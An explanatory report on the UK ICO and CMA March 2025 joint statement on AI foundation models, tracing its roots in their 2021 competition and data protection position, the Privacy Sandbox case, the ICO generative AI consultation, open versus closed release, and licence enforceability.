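# The UK ICO and CMA joint statement on foundation models (March 2025)

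## The two regulators and their 2021 position on competition and data protection

On 25 March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, published a joint position on foundation models. These are AI models that developers train on large amounts of data and that other firms can adapt to many tasks. The statement, a short article by Stephen Almond of the ICO and Will Hayter of the CMA titled *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, discusses how UK law applies to models that developers release openly and to models that they keep closed. Its reasoning goes back to the two regulators' 2021 joint statement, *Competition and data protection in digital markets*, which dealt with search engines, social media and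 online advertising.

The CMA and the ICO formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) with the communications regulator Ofcom in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. *The intersection between competition and data privacy* (2024), a note by the CMA and ICO for the OECD, describes the forum as voluntary. The forum coordinates work where its members' remits overlap, and each member still applies its own law.

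Legislation has since abolished the office of Information Commissioner and passed its functions to a new Information Commission (ICO, *The Information Commission*, 2025). The handover took place on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body keeps the old one's powers over personal data, and "ICO" remains a convenient name for both.

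### Data protection law in outline

UK data protection law applies to personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. Information without a name is still personal data if someone can use it, alone or combined with other information, to tell one individual apart from others. The law gives extra protection to special category data, which covers information revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

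In 2021, the CMA and ICO described data protection law as flexible. They said it makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, responsible for justifying those decisions and requires it to consider how likely its processing is to harm people and how severe the harm could be.

A controller also needs a lawful basis, one of the grounds on which the law permits processing. Consent is the best known, and it is valid only if the individual gives it freely. Another ground, legitimate interests, lets a controller process data without consent, but a sound business purpose is not enough. The controller must also consider the nature and context of the processing, the risks to the people affected and any other relevant law. In a footnote, the CMA and ICO add that an interest is not legitimate if the processing has negative effects under other applicable law.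 They do not mention competition law there, though the wording could cover it.

In 2019 the ICO reviewed real-time bidding, the automated auctions that sell advertising space on web pages. It found that some firms relied on legitimate interests to place advertising cookies on people's devices, although the UK's separate rules on electronic communications require consent for that. Others processed special category data, which needs explicit consent in that setting, but used consent tools that could not collect explicit consent.

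Controllers also have a duty of data protection by design and by default, which means building the law's principles into a product while developing it. These principles include fairness, security, purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose the controller collected it for) and data minimisation (using no more data than that purpose needs).

### Why data bears on market power

The economic half of the 2021 statement draws on the CMA's market study of online platforms and digital advertising, which the CMA finished in July 2020. The argument starts from the fact that a firm that shares a dataset still has it. Copying data costs next to nothing, whereas collecting it can cost a great deal. Combining datasets also adds value, because it can yield insights, sometimes unexpected ones, that no single dataset would.

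These properties mean that society benefits when data is shared widely. But the data is valuable and expensive to collect, so the firm that paid for it has reason to keep others out. The CMA and ICO conclude that data markets tend towards concentration and that unequal access to data can be a barrier to competition.

Search is their clearest example. A search engine records what people type, which results they choose and how long they stay on a page, and trains its algorithms on those records. More records generally make the results more relevant. Google had held around 90% of search traffic over the previous decade, and the CMA concluded that its advantage was self-reinforcing, because better results brought more users, whose data improved the results further. The CMA found that Google and Facebook had similar advantages in advertising. They could build fuller profiles of users than rival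 publishers could, and could follow those users across more sites to show advertisers that an advert had worked. The CMA judged that rivals could not overcome the two companies' data advantages without regulatory intervention.

The regulators argue that healthy competition depends on a level playing field between firms and does not necessarily require more personal data in circulation. They say a regulator can level the field by restricting what the leading firm may do with data, as well as by giving data to its competitors. Most of their argument about how competition law and data protection law fit together depends on this point.

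### Where the two aims support each other

The first area of common ground the CMA and ICO identify is user choice. Firms have a reason to compete on privacy, as one aspect of quality, only if users can leave a service over it. The CMA had found social media platforms offering "take it or leave it" terms, which required users to accept personalised advertising to use the service. It considered this especially worrying where the platform had market power, as Facebook did. Someone whose friends and family were all on Facebook had no real alternative to accepting its terms.

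Such terms can also be a problem under data protection law, even when they raise no competition concern. Where a firm relies on consent, or the cookie rules require it, the consent must be freely given, and a "take it or leave it" offer can put that in doubt whether or not the firm has market power. In the regulators' view, a firm may still offer people something in return for agreeing, provided the offer does not unduly influence them.

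The regulators also distinguish consent from control. People can have control over their data when the controller relies on another lawful basis, and consent is sometimes inappropriate. The regulators don't expect much from long menus of options either, because people have limited time and tend to accept defaults. Both want firms to set defaults in the user's interest. The CMA had recommended a "Fairness by Design" duty, which would have required platforms with market power to design choices so that users could make informed decisions about their data.

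The CMA and ICO next argue that if every firm has to follow the same clear rules and standards, none can get ahead by ignoring them, and firms compete instead on things like better privacy controls and tools for moving one's data elsewhere. Clear guidance also gives firms the confidence to share data lawfully. The argument is plausible, but the regulators present it mainly as a point of principle and do not describe a market where this had already happened.

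Limits on combining data are the most concrete of the three synergies. The CMA's market study had considered "data silos", which would stop a platform with market power from merging datasets to target and measure advertising. Silos would both reduce the processing of personal data and shrink the platform's lead over its rivals. They could also remove some efficiencies, as the regulators acknowledge, because combining data often makes it useful.

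### Two tensions, and the argument about corporate groups

Giving rivals access to data is harder to reconcile with data protection. Access might help a new search engine or publisher catch up, but if the data is personal, more controllers process it. The CMA and ICO say that data protection law permits fair and proportionate sharing, so a regulator can order access if it limits the order to what is necessary and builds in safeguards from the start. They do not design a remedy that meets these conditions.

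The other tension comes from how firms interpret data protection law. This part of the 2021 statement is the closest to the 2025 warning against using that law as a shield from competition. The regulators ask what would follow if transfers of personal data between businesses under one owner were acceptable in principle, but transfers between independent businesses were not. They assume that the independent businesses do the same job as the platform's own, process the data on the same basis and meet the same standards, so that ownership is the only difference.

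Competition would suffer because a firm that wanted to use more personal data would have a strong incentive to buy its suppliers, customers or competitors. Once they were part of the same company, they could share data that they were forbidden to share as separate firms. Start-ups and other specialised firms would also lose access to data that an integrated platform could still move around internally.

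The reading also gets data protection law wrong. A transfer between two units of one company must comply with the law like any other, and allowing it without scrutiny could harm the people whose data it is, for instance by leaving them with less control and giving the platform more power over them. The best legal support for the reading is a recital of the UK GDPR (an explanatory passage accompanying its articles), which recognises that companies in a group may have a legitimate interest in passing personal data among themselves for internal administration, such as handling employees' or clients' records. The recital does not cover other uses just because they are profitable, and even for internal administration the company must satisfy the other principles, including transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation.

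The CMA and ICO conclude that neither competition law nor data protection law allows a "rule of thumb" that permits data transfers within a corporate group and forbids them outside it. They accept the findings of the ICO's review of real-time bidding, in which detailed profiles passed among many unconnected companies with little transparency and no guarantee of security once the data had moved on. But they attribute those faults to how the firms processed the data, which a regulator has to examine in practice and cannot deduce from ownership. They therefore say each case needs its own assessment, whatever the company's size or business model.

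The 2021 statement is persuasive as a reading of the law but leaves a good deal open as guidance. Ownership does not settle whether a firm should share data with an outsider, and the statement provides no test for deciding. The regulators wrote that significant challenges remained and needed more detailed consideration.

### The Privacy Sandbox case

Google had already given the regulators a current example in January 2020, when it announced that it would remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser within two years. These are small files that a site other than the one a person is visiting stores in the browser, and advertising firms use them to recognise the person across websites. Google planned to replace some of their functions with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of new tools that would involve less tracking.

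The change had a real privacy justification, but it also posed a commercial threat. Chrome accounted for around half or more of page views. In a trial that Google ran, publishers lost about 70% of their revenue in the short run when they could not offer personalised advertising but their competitors could. Google would still have had the data from its own services. The plan thus closely resembled the corporate group argument, in that it would have stopped data flowing between independent firms but not within one large firm.

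The CMA opened an investigation into Google in January 2021. Its *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) sets out its concerns that rivals would lose the ability to track users while Google kept it, that Google could design the new tools to favour its own advertising business, and that Chrome users might face unfair terms over the use of their data. The CMA accepted binding commitments from Google on 11 February 2022 and closed the investigation without deciding whether Google had broken the law.

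Under the commitments, Google (2022) agreed to test the tools with the CMA's involvement and not to favour its own advertising services. It also agreed to wait at least 60 days between giving notice and removing the cookies, which the CMA could extend to 120. Once the cookies had gone, Google would not use people's Chrome browsing history to target advertising. It could still use data from its other services to target adverts on its own sites, but the CMA said it could consider separating more of that data if concerns remained before Google removed the cookies.

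The ICO's role was formal but advisory. Privacy outcomes and compliance with data protection principles came first in the list of criteria for judging the tools, which also included effects on competition, publishers and users. The CMA promised to involve the ICO in assessing the tools, and had to consult it before telling Google, during the waiting period, that competition concerns remained. Only the CMA could act on those concerns under the commitments. The ICO (2022) welcomed the arrangement because it obliged Google to consider privacy and competition together, and the CMA (2022) presented it as evidence of the partnership the two had described in 2021. The earlier question about ownership also came up in the consultation. In its response, *Google Appendices 2 3 and 4*, the CMA denied that Google's first draft had treated data a firm collects from its own users as more secure than data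 it gets from others.

In June 2024 the CMA and ICO told the OECD that Google intended to remove third-party cookies from Chrome in early 2025. A month later Google dropped the plan and proposed a prompt that would let each user decide. The ICO (2024) said it was disappointed because it had thought since 2019 that blocking these cookies would be good for consumers. The CMA still had competition concerns, because a prompt could also take cookies away from Google's rivals, and it began discussing new commitments with Google. The CMA (2024) also reported a continuing risk that Google and others would use the new tools in breach of data protection law.

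In April 2025 Google also abandoned the prompt, and in May it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation objected, among them advertising technology firms, publishers and industry associations. Several argued that Google could change its mind again once the CMA stopped monitoring it. The CMA (2025) replied that the legal test was whether its concerns still arose, and that it did not have to show they could never return. Those concerns had rested on Google's plan to remove the cookies, which Google had dropped. The CMA released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025, more than two years early. On the same day Google announced that it was retiring several of the main Privacy Sandbox tools.

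The outcome supports the 2021 position only in part. The two regulators examined one company's plan together, and rivals did not lose the cookies, but the ICO did not get the privacy gain it had hoped for. The CMA's assessment of the test results suggests that this gain was hard to get because publishers' revenue would have stayed materially lower if the new tools had replaced cookies without being changed. In 2021 the regulators had been confident that careful design could resolve such conflicts, but nobody found a design that did so here. Google backed out, so the CMA never had to decide whether a version of the plan was good enough for both competition and privacy.

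The CMA noted in its release decision that Google still had data advantages from its wide range of services, although they no longer mattered to the specific concern about removing cookies. If Google restricts tracking by rivals in future, the CMA can open a new case under competition law or use its newer powers over firms with strategic market status, a designation for companies with entrenched power in a digital activity.

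## How the statement came about, May 2023 to March 2025

The 2025 statement combined two pieces of work that the regulators had begun separately. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked regulators to consider how they could support AI innovation within five general principles, including safety and fairness. The CMA responded on 4 May 2023 by opening a review of the market for foundation models. In January 2024 the ICO began a consultation on generative AI, which includes models that produce text, images, audio or video.

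### What the CMA found about data

The CMA published its initial report, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), on 18 September 2023. In April 2024 it published a short update paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), and the longer *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024). By then it was worried that a few large technology companies were active at every stage, from computer chips and data to the products people use. It counted over 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or the chip supplier Nvidia. It feared that such companies could withhold what rivals need to build models, use their existing products to steer customers towards their own models, and extend their power through partnerships.

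Developers need data, along with computing power, expertise and money. Many developers of both open and closed models train on data from web scraping, in which software automatically copies pages from the internet. Some also use synthetic (artificially generated) data or license data from other companies. OpenAI, for example, had made a deal with the publisher Axel Springer, and Google with the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.

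Rivals have the most difficulty getting data that a developer already holds from its other businesses. *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, quotes the CMA's initial finding that vertically integrated firms, which operate at several stages of the supply chain, "may have easier access to proprietary data". Records of how people use social media are one example. In the technical report, the CMA cited a claim by Meta's chief executive that the company's stock of publicly shared images and videos was larger than Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

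The evidence that such data gave its owners a decisive lead was mixed. The CMA found no single "must-have" source, and one firm it consulted thought this kind of data mattered less for tasks such as summarising. It was also unclear whether models improved with use in the way search engines do. One contributor suggested that models might learn from users' feedback, but another said that it could not currently retrain its models on feedback and that doing so would be very expensive. The CMA was mainly concerned that some datasets might become essential in future and that large companies could secure exclusive access to them.

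Limits on scraping could make that future more likely. If developers could no longer scrape freely, companies with their own data or the money to license data would gain an advantage. Companies that had trained models before the law became clear might also keep a lead over later entrants. The CMA acknowledged that data protection was outside its remit, but warned that rules only large firms could afford to follow would keep smaller ones out. It also thought well-targeted rules could help competition by giving consumers more confidence in AI.

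### The six principles and the choice between open and closed

The CMA had proposed seven principles for the market in September 2023. In April 2024 it merged "flexibility" into "choice", because both concerned people's freedom to decide how to use models, and confirmed six:

- Access: developers can get data, computing power and expertise without undue restriction.
- Diversity: the market sustains different types of model, business models and ways of releasing models.
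- Choice: businesses and consumers can decide how to use models and can switch without being locked in.
- Fair dealing: firms do not use anti-competitive bundling, tying or favouring of their own products.
- Transparency: businesses and consumers have enough information about the risks and benefits.
- Accountability: every firm in the supply chain takes responsibility for what it controls.

The CMA urged firms to follow these principles, but they are not binding. It still has to rely on competition or consumer law to act against a firm.

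The principle of diversity led the CMA to look closely at how developers release models. With open-access release, which the CMA called "open-source" at the time, anyone can obtain key parts of a model, such as its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. With closed-access release, the developer keeps these parts private. Customers usually reach the model, which the developer runs, by sending requests from their own software through an API. Firms and others told the CMA not to treat release as a choice between two options. The CMA's technical report reproduced a six-level scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman, from fully closed to fully open.

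The CMA saw uses for both closed and open models. An API lets a business try different models before choosing one, but offers limited flexibility and leaves the business dependent on a supplier that might withdraw the model. With an open model, a business can do more of the work in-house, and university researchers or small firms that lack the resources to train their own can build on it. Outsiders can also examine it for faults. Some businesses start with a closed model and move to an open one later, and others use both.

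Open models were plentiful at the time. Stanford researchers' figures showed 52 open releases between September 2023 and March 2024, against 21 closed or limited ones. But the CMA was unsure that this would last. Many of the most capable open models came from well-funded companies, including Meta and Google, so the supply might depend on the companies that open models were supposed to challenge. Developers could also release early models openly and close later ones. The French company Mistral released its first models openly in 2023, then put its newest ones under paid commercial licences in 2024.

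The CMA thought that both approaches carried risks and needed safeguards, and that regulation should not burden open models disproportionately. It did not tell individual firms which approach to take, but said it would be concerned if open models disappeared from the market and left people with less choice.

### The ICO's consultation

The ICO issued five calls for evidence on how data protection law applies to generative AI. It published its conclusions, *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024), on 12 December. In a blog post that day, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information* (2024), it reported "a serious lack of transparency" in the industry, especially about training data.

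| Subject of the call | Month in 2024 | Organisations responding | Members of the public | Survey respondents who agreed with the ICO | Position in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for web scraping | January | 77 | 16 | 19 of 31 | Updated |
| Purpose limitation | February | 46 | 1 | 12 of 16 | Kept |
| Accuracy | April | 25 | 1 | 4 of 9 | Kept |
| People's rights | May | 28 | 3 | 3 of 6 | Updated |
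| Controllers in the supply chain | August | 16 | 1 | 5 of 7 | Kept |

Too few people answered the survey for the agreement figures to represent the industry's views. The creative industries were the largest group of respondents in each of the first four calls, and technology firms were the largest in the last.

### Legitimate interests as the basis for scraping

The ICO concluded that, with current practices, legitimate interests is the only lawful basis available for training generative AI on personal data scraped from the web. Consent is unlikely to work because developers have no direct relationship with the people concerned, who could not have foreseen this use when they shared their data. They also could not easily withdraw consent if removing their data meant retraining the model. Developers have no contract with these people, no legal duty to scrape and no official task that requires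 it. The remaining basis, protecting someone's life, does not apply to training a model.

The legitimate interests test has three parts. The developer must first identify a specific purpose. Many respondents argued that generative AI benefits society because it is innovative, but the ICO replied that developers need evidence of the benefits.

Next, the developer must show that scraping is necessary. In January the ICO had thought that most training probably required it. Respondents, especially those from the creative industries, pointed to alternatives such as licensing data that publishers collect openly from people. The ICO then called the question unsettled and expected developers to explain why they could not use another source.

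Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against those of the people whose data it uses. The ICO calls scraping "invisible processing" because people who do not know about it cannot exercise their rights. Respondents suggested many technical safeguards but provided little verifiable evidence that these worked. The ICO therefore warned that developers might struggle to pass this part of the test, and told them to start by being much more transparent. They should also count financial harm, such as a fashion model losing work to a digital copy of herself.

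Some respondents argued that licences and terms of use would protect people from what others did with open-access models. The ICO accepted this only if the terms contained data protection requirements and the developer could show that users met them. This condition is hard to meet when anyone can download the model. One respondent objected that making developers impose such controls would have "a fundamental chilling effect" on open development in the UK.

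The ICO's position is also in tension with the CMA's findings. Licensed data may be fairer to the people it describes, but a move away from scraping favours companies that can pay for licences or already have their own data. The consultation did little to measure this effect. Of the roughly 50 respondents who commented on the impact of the first call, only two listed the cost of proprietary datasets.

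### People's rights over training data

Data protection law gives people rights over their personal data, including rights to have it corrected or erased. Developers told the ICO that these rights were difficult to honour once the data had been used to train a model. Many preferred output filters, which check what a model produces and block certain responses.

The ICO said that filters, which can stop a chatbot from giving out someone's address, might not be enough because they do not remove the data from the model. Civil society groups added that users could get around filters with carefully written prompts. Retraining a model to delete the data was slow and expensive. Machine unlearning adjusts a model to remove the influence of particular data, but the ICO considered it unworkable for large models at that stage.

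The ICO nevertheless insisted that developers need a way to handle requests about the training data, and about the model itself if it contains personal data. It warned that their processing may be unlawful without one. It did not identify a method that would satisfy this duty for a large model, which left a considerable gap between the law and what developers said they could do.

The right to erasure does not apply if a developer relying on legitimate interests has an overriding reason to keep processing the data, though the developer must consider each request individually. Developers disputed whether models "store" personal data. The ICO replied that a model may embed training data in a retrievable form, but said it needed more research on when this happens. It was stricter about Article 11 of the UK GDPR, which deals with data that a controller cannot link to an identifiable individual.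 Developers who rely on Article 11 must show that they cannot identify the individual and must let people supply information that would identify them.

### Who answers for the data

Several firms may handle personal data between the training of a model and its use in a product. In *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the ICO explained that the firms' legal roles depend on who decides in practice why and how to process the data, regardless of their contract. Firms that decide together are joint controllers, while a processor only follows a controller's instructions. The developer is the controller when it chooses the training data and trains the model.

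The ICO thought that the developer of a closed-access model and the firm using it, the deployer, would often be joint controllers. For example, a law firm that uses a closed model to summarise documents chooses the purpose, but the developer has already chosen the training data, design and safety measures, and may not reveal enough for the law firm to judge them.

Most technology firms and trade bodies disagreed, arguing that developers had too little influence over deployment and were only processors. One trade body also feared that the stronger party in a joint arrangement would push its obligations onto the weaker one. The ICO kept its position but explained that joint controllers do not have to share every responsibility equally. It also rejected the argument that a developer remains a processor when it uses a deployer's data to improve its own model.

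With an open-access model, a firm that adapts it and runs it on its own computers is more likely to be a separate controller. This may reduce the original developer's responsibility for what others do later, but the developer is still responsible for releasing the model. If the weights, code or training data contain personal data, the ICO treats publishing them as a further act of processing, which must be fair, lawful and transparent. The decision to publish is more serious for an open model because the developer cannot take the release back and others may remove its security measures. The ICO advised developers to erase or anonymise the personal data first or, if that was impossible, to restrict access.

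### The promised joint text

The CMA announced the joint statement in April 2024, as part of its programme for that year. The statement was to cover how competition, consumer protection and data protection interact in foundation models. In their note for the OECD's June meeting, the CMA and ICO said they expected to publish it "later in the year" and would draw on the CMA's review and the ICO's consultation. In July, the CMA issued a separate statement with the EU and US competition authorities, *Joint Statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*.

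In December the ICO still described the promised joint statement as "forthcoming" and said that its own final positions would align with it. *AI foundation models' competition, privacy nexus to be outlined in UK joint paper* (Figueiredo, 2025), a report for the news service MLex dated 11 February, quoted an ICO director who told a conference that the paper would explain what companies "need to do to be able to comply" with each set of rules. Figueiredo also expected it to discuss open and closed models. The article by Almond and Hayter appeared six weeks later.

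DRCF documents indicate that this article was the promised statement. The DRCF wrote in its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) that the regulators' cooperation on foundation models had "culminated in" the article. Its *2025/26 Workplan* (2025) commits the CMA and ICO to further discussions on the subject but lists no second joint paper.

None of these documents explains why publication slipped into 2025. The consultation may have contributed, since the ICO issued its last call in August 2024 and did not settle its positions until December. According to the workplan, the regulators dropped a separate plan to update their 2021 statement because the timing of changes to data protection legislation had shifted. The CMA had promised a further update on foundation models for autumn 2024, but the timetable on its review page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), ends with the technical report of 16 April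 2024.

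## What the statement of 25 March 2025 says

The DRCF published the 2025 statement on its website. Almond signed it as the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk, and Hayter as the CMA's executive director for digital markets. The statement's twelve footnotes link to the regulators' earlier, more detailed work.

The ICO had promised an "upcoming Joint Statement on Foundation Models" in *The Information Commissioner's response to the UK Government's consultation on copyright*. The law firms RPC, in *ICO and CMA release joint statement on AI foundation models*, and Osborne Clarke, in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), also called it a joint statement. The name makes no legal difference. The statement explains existing law and creates no duty, so a regulator could act against a firm only for breaking data protection, competition or consumer law.

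Almond and Hayter mostly write that developers "should consider" or "may consider" a measure. Where they call something compulsory, the obligation comes from legislation. In one footnote, for example, they remind developers that data protection by design and default is a legal requirement. In another, they warn that the ICO's 2024 consultation response does not cover everything the ICO expects and refer readers to its main guidance on AI. The regulators also say they will publish updates if new issues arise or their views change.

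### The position on release

Businesses had told the regulators they thought the CMA or the ICO favoured certain types of release. Almond and Hayter deny this. They describe openness as a spectrum on which a developer may publish some parts of a model, keep others private, and change its approach over time. G7 ministers have also rejected a simple division into open and closed, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*.

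According to the statement, open release makes it easier for businesses to obtain and adapt a model, and lets outsiders look for faults. That can help businesses comply with consumer law, which requires those using AI to promote or supply a product to make sure the information the AI generates does not mislead people. Closed release lets the developer keep control of the model.

As long as firms comply with the law, the regulators "do not endorse or oppose a particular approach". They leave the choice to each firm, and they welcome a variety of models because variety gives deployers more options. They care whether the developer has suitable safeguards for personal data and consumers.

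### What the regulators ask of developers

A developer that releases an open-access model trained on personal data should consider the consequences of losing control over how the model is used. It needs to build technical and organisational safeguards into the model from the start. It may also use a licence or terms of use to require deployers to handle personal data lawfully but, as the ICO said in 2024, it must show that the licence or terms work in practice.

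The developer of a closed-access model may be able to rely more on technical controls. If customers access the model through an API, the developer can monitor what they do and intervene to stop misuse. Almond and Hayter consider it crucial that the developer also gives deployers the right information about the model, its training data and its risks, since deployers cannot inspect the model themselves.

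Both kinds of developer have to be open about how they developed the model. Without that information, a deployer cannot make informed decisions about personal data or check that it is meeting its own legal duties. The regulators do not list what developers must disclose, but the ICO had already indicated some of what they may withhold. In 2024 it said that data protection law recognises trade secrets, and that a meaningful explanation need not include source code or proprietary algorithms.

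### Three points carried over from 2021

The last part of the 2025 statement applies three themes of the 2021 statement to foundation models. On user choice and control, the regulators want firms to be honest about how they collect and use personal data, because otherwise people cannot exercise their rights or choose sensibly between products. In 2021 the regulators also discussed "take it or leave it" terms and the design of default settings, but they leave out both here.

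The statement next discusses a level playing field for data access. In 2021 the regulators treated rivals' access to personal data as a source of tension between their two regimes. They now emphasise that data protection law can help firms share data fairly and proportionately, and they warn businesses against protecting themselves from competition by reading that law as "unduly restrictive of access to personal data". They do not repeat their earlier point that a regulator can also level the field by limiting what a leading firm does with its own data.

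The last theme is accountability along the supply chain. Firms have more reason to prevent harm when it is clear who is responsible for what. The regulators again stress that developers must give deployers enough information to check their own compliance.

Almond and Hayter do not discuss consent as a lawful basis, and they address the choice of basis only in a footnote that refers to the ICO's conclusions on web scraping. They name no company and do not analyse any firm's market power. They mention strategic market status only when listing investigations on which the regulators will work together.

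### A worked example: a retailer's chatbot

In this hypothetical case, a developer subject to UK law trains a language model on text scraped from the web, including personal data. A UK retailer wants to build a chatbot on it to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. The developer either publishes the weights, which the retailer downloads and runs on its own computers, or keeps them and sells access through an API. The table applies the 2025 statement and the ICO positions it cites to this case.

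| | Published weights | API access |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for scraping and training | Developer | Developer |
| Controller for customers' messages | Retailer | Retailer, with the developer as its processor or a joint controller |
| Developer's means of preventing misuse | Removing personal data before release; design measures; licence terms | Limits on queries; output filters; monitoring; contract terms |
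| Information the developer should provide | How it developed the model | How it developed the model, including its training data and risks |
| Responsibility for what the chatbot tells shoppers about products | Retailer | Retailer |

In both cases the developer has to justify the scraping under the legitimate interests test, but the form of release affects how easily it can do so. In its *Generative AI first call for evidence*, the ICO asked how developers could ensure that later uses of a model would respect people's rights if they did not know what those uses would be. With an API, the developer can block risky queries and keep records of how the retailer uses the model. Once it has published the weights, it may not know the retailer exists. If it had justified the scraping by its benefits to society, it would struggle to show those benefits had occurred. It could rely on its commercial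 interest instead, but would still have to weigh the risks to people.

Before publishing the weights, the developer must also work out whether they contain personal data. The law on this is unsettled. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court held that a model's weights were not infringing copies because they had never stored the copyright works. A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* says this may conflict with how data protection regulators answer a similar question about personal data.

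With an open model, the retailer has more control and can keep customers' messages on its own systems, but it needs separate software to run the model. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm Cooley, adds that such models often come with their own terms on commercial use, redistribution and attribution, which the retailer would have to check.

With an API, the main difficulty is deciding who is responsible for customers' data. If the retailer sends the developer old customer conversations to adapt the model, the ICO considers the developer a processor if the retailer has real influence over how the work is done, and a joint controller if not. The same test applies to running the adapted model. Using customers' chats to train the developer's next general model is a new purpose. A developer that was a processor could do this only if the retailer agreed to pass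 it the data, with the developer acting as a separate controller. A developer that was a joint controller would become a separate controller for that training and would need a data-sharing arrangement with the retailer.

The retailer cannot assume that the developer's standard contract describes these roles correctly. Kathryn Wynn, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, warned that developers may sell access on fixed terms that treat every customer as the controller and the developer as a processor. In *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, the ICO confirmed that such a contract does not override the facts. Before signing, the retailer should therefore ask how the model works and who makes the main decisions.

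### A second example: a platform and a rival assistant

In another invented case, a platform stores people's messages and calendars and offers its own AI assistant. A start-up with a competing assistant asks for access to the data of users who have signed up for its service. The platform refuses, saying that data protection law prevents it from sharing the data.

The 2025 statement suggests several questions. Is the platform protecting its users or its market position? Does the law forbid the transfer, or could the platform share less data with better safeguards? Does the platform's own assistant use the same data? If so, under the regulators' 2021 reasoning on corporate groups, common ownership alone cannot justify treating the two differently.

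The refusal might still be justified. The messages include those of people who never signed up with the start-up, and the start-up's security might be poor.

It is also unclear whether the platform has to share the data at all. Data protection law may permit a transfer without requiring it, and the 2025 statement creates no duty to share. Competition law might create one, but that could depend on the platform's market power, which Almond and Hayter do not discuss. They also do not explain whether the users' sign-up would count as valid consent, who would have to prove what, or which regulator the start-up should approach. Their warning concerns firms that read the law restrictively to avoid competition, so it may not cover a platform that has made an honest mistake.

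They also do not mention data portability, people's right to move some of their data to another service. A DRCF advice service had published a case study on portability requests during the previous year. The DRCF also listed data access, data sharing and interoperability among the subjects the two regulators would keep working on, so the regulators evidently did not think the 2025 statement had settled them.

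### Published reactions

Few people published reactions to the 2025 statement, and those who did were mostly lawyers. Slaughter and May welcomed the regulators' cooperation and hoped that further guidance would soon reflect firms' practical experience. Osborne Clarke and RPC summarised the text without criticising it.

The most critical response was *ICO and CMA publish joint article concerning safeguards to protect data privacy*, by Freeths, another law firm. Freeths approved of the support for innovation but questioned the assumption that existing law was adequate, since Parliament had not written it with foundation models in mind. It asked whether the UK needed AI-specific legislation, for example to strengthen transparency duties. It gave no example of a harm that existing law would fail to cover, so its criticism is hard to assess.

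No model developer, trade body or civil society group appears to have published a response to the statement. The closest evidence from industry is Open Loop's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025), published a month earlier. Meta created the Open Loop programme and ran it with the consultancy Accenture. The 14 UK organisations that took part were unsure how different regulations interacted, especially on data use and access. Open Loop asked regulators to clarify the responsibilities of businesses that use open-source models, particularly under data protection law.

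The sample was small, and Meta, which released open models itself, had an interest in the answer. But the request was reasonable, and the 2025 statement meets it only in general terms. The statement says that a business must check its own compliance and that developers should help, but the business must consult the ICO's other documents to find out which role it plays.

### Can a licence bind unknown users?

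A software licence normally relies on copyright: users need permission to copy the code, and the owner grants it on certain conditions. It is doubtful whether copyright protects model weights, which are produced by automated training. Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that under US law it largely does not, which makes it unclear whether developers have anything to license. They found that no developer had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also reports no settled precedent, and the European law firm Schoenherr has raised the same doubt.

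A developer could try to rely on contract law instead, but a contract generally binds only those who agree to it, and anyone can pass published weights on to someone who has not agreed. In the US, federal copyright law may also override some contract claims. This problem does not arise in the same form in the UK.

Applications often drop the licence terms of the models they use. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, to about 136,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the application's developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. They kept licences written for machine learning, which may forbid particular uses, in only 0.4% of cases. These figures cover public code and popular models, so they may not describe a retailer's private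 system. An application can also drop a licence without doing anything the licence forbids. Even so, the figures suggest that a developer who must show that its terms work may find this difficult.

Licences that limit how people use a model also conflict with the usual meaning of open source. OpenUK (2024), which represents open-source developers, told the ICO that a key feature of open-source licences is that they do not restrict who may use the code or for what purpose. A developer that wants to impose such limits therefore has to write its own licence or choose a specialised one. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), the main weakness of specialised licences is that they are hard to enforce against later users.

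In the regulators' defence, they present licences as an option and do not assume that they work. UK deployers must also obey data protection law whatever the licence terms, so the retailer in the example would still be barred from misusing its customers' data if the developer's terms were unenforceable. Better monitoring might also help, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) calls for tools to provide it. This defence is convincing for identifiable UK businesses, but much less so for anonymous users or those abroad. Developers of open models would be safer removing personal data before release than relying on a licence to control later use.

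### Is the neutrality real?

The regulators are neutral between open and closed releases only when both comply with the law, and a closed release can make compliance easier to show. A developer that provides a model through an API has controls and records that it loses if it publishes the weights. The ICO also advises developers to restrict access to a model when they cannot remove or anonymise the personal data in it, which favours a closed release. The 2025 statement cites the document containing this advice but does not mention the advice.

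One good reply is that the law applies the same principles to everyone, and it is reasonable to expect different safeguards where the risks differ. Another is that closed release brings its own burdens, because the developer remains involved when customers use the model and may share responsibility for their data. A developer that publishes its weights may have no role in the retailer's handling of customer messages. CIPL (2024), an industry-backed privacy think tank, objected to the ICO's position on shared responsibility, arguing that joint controllership should not be the starting assumption.

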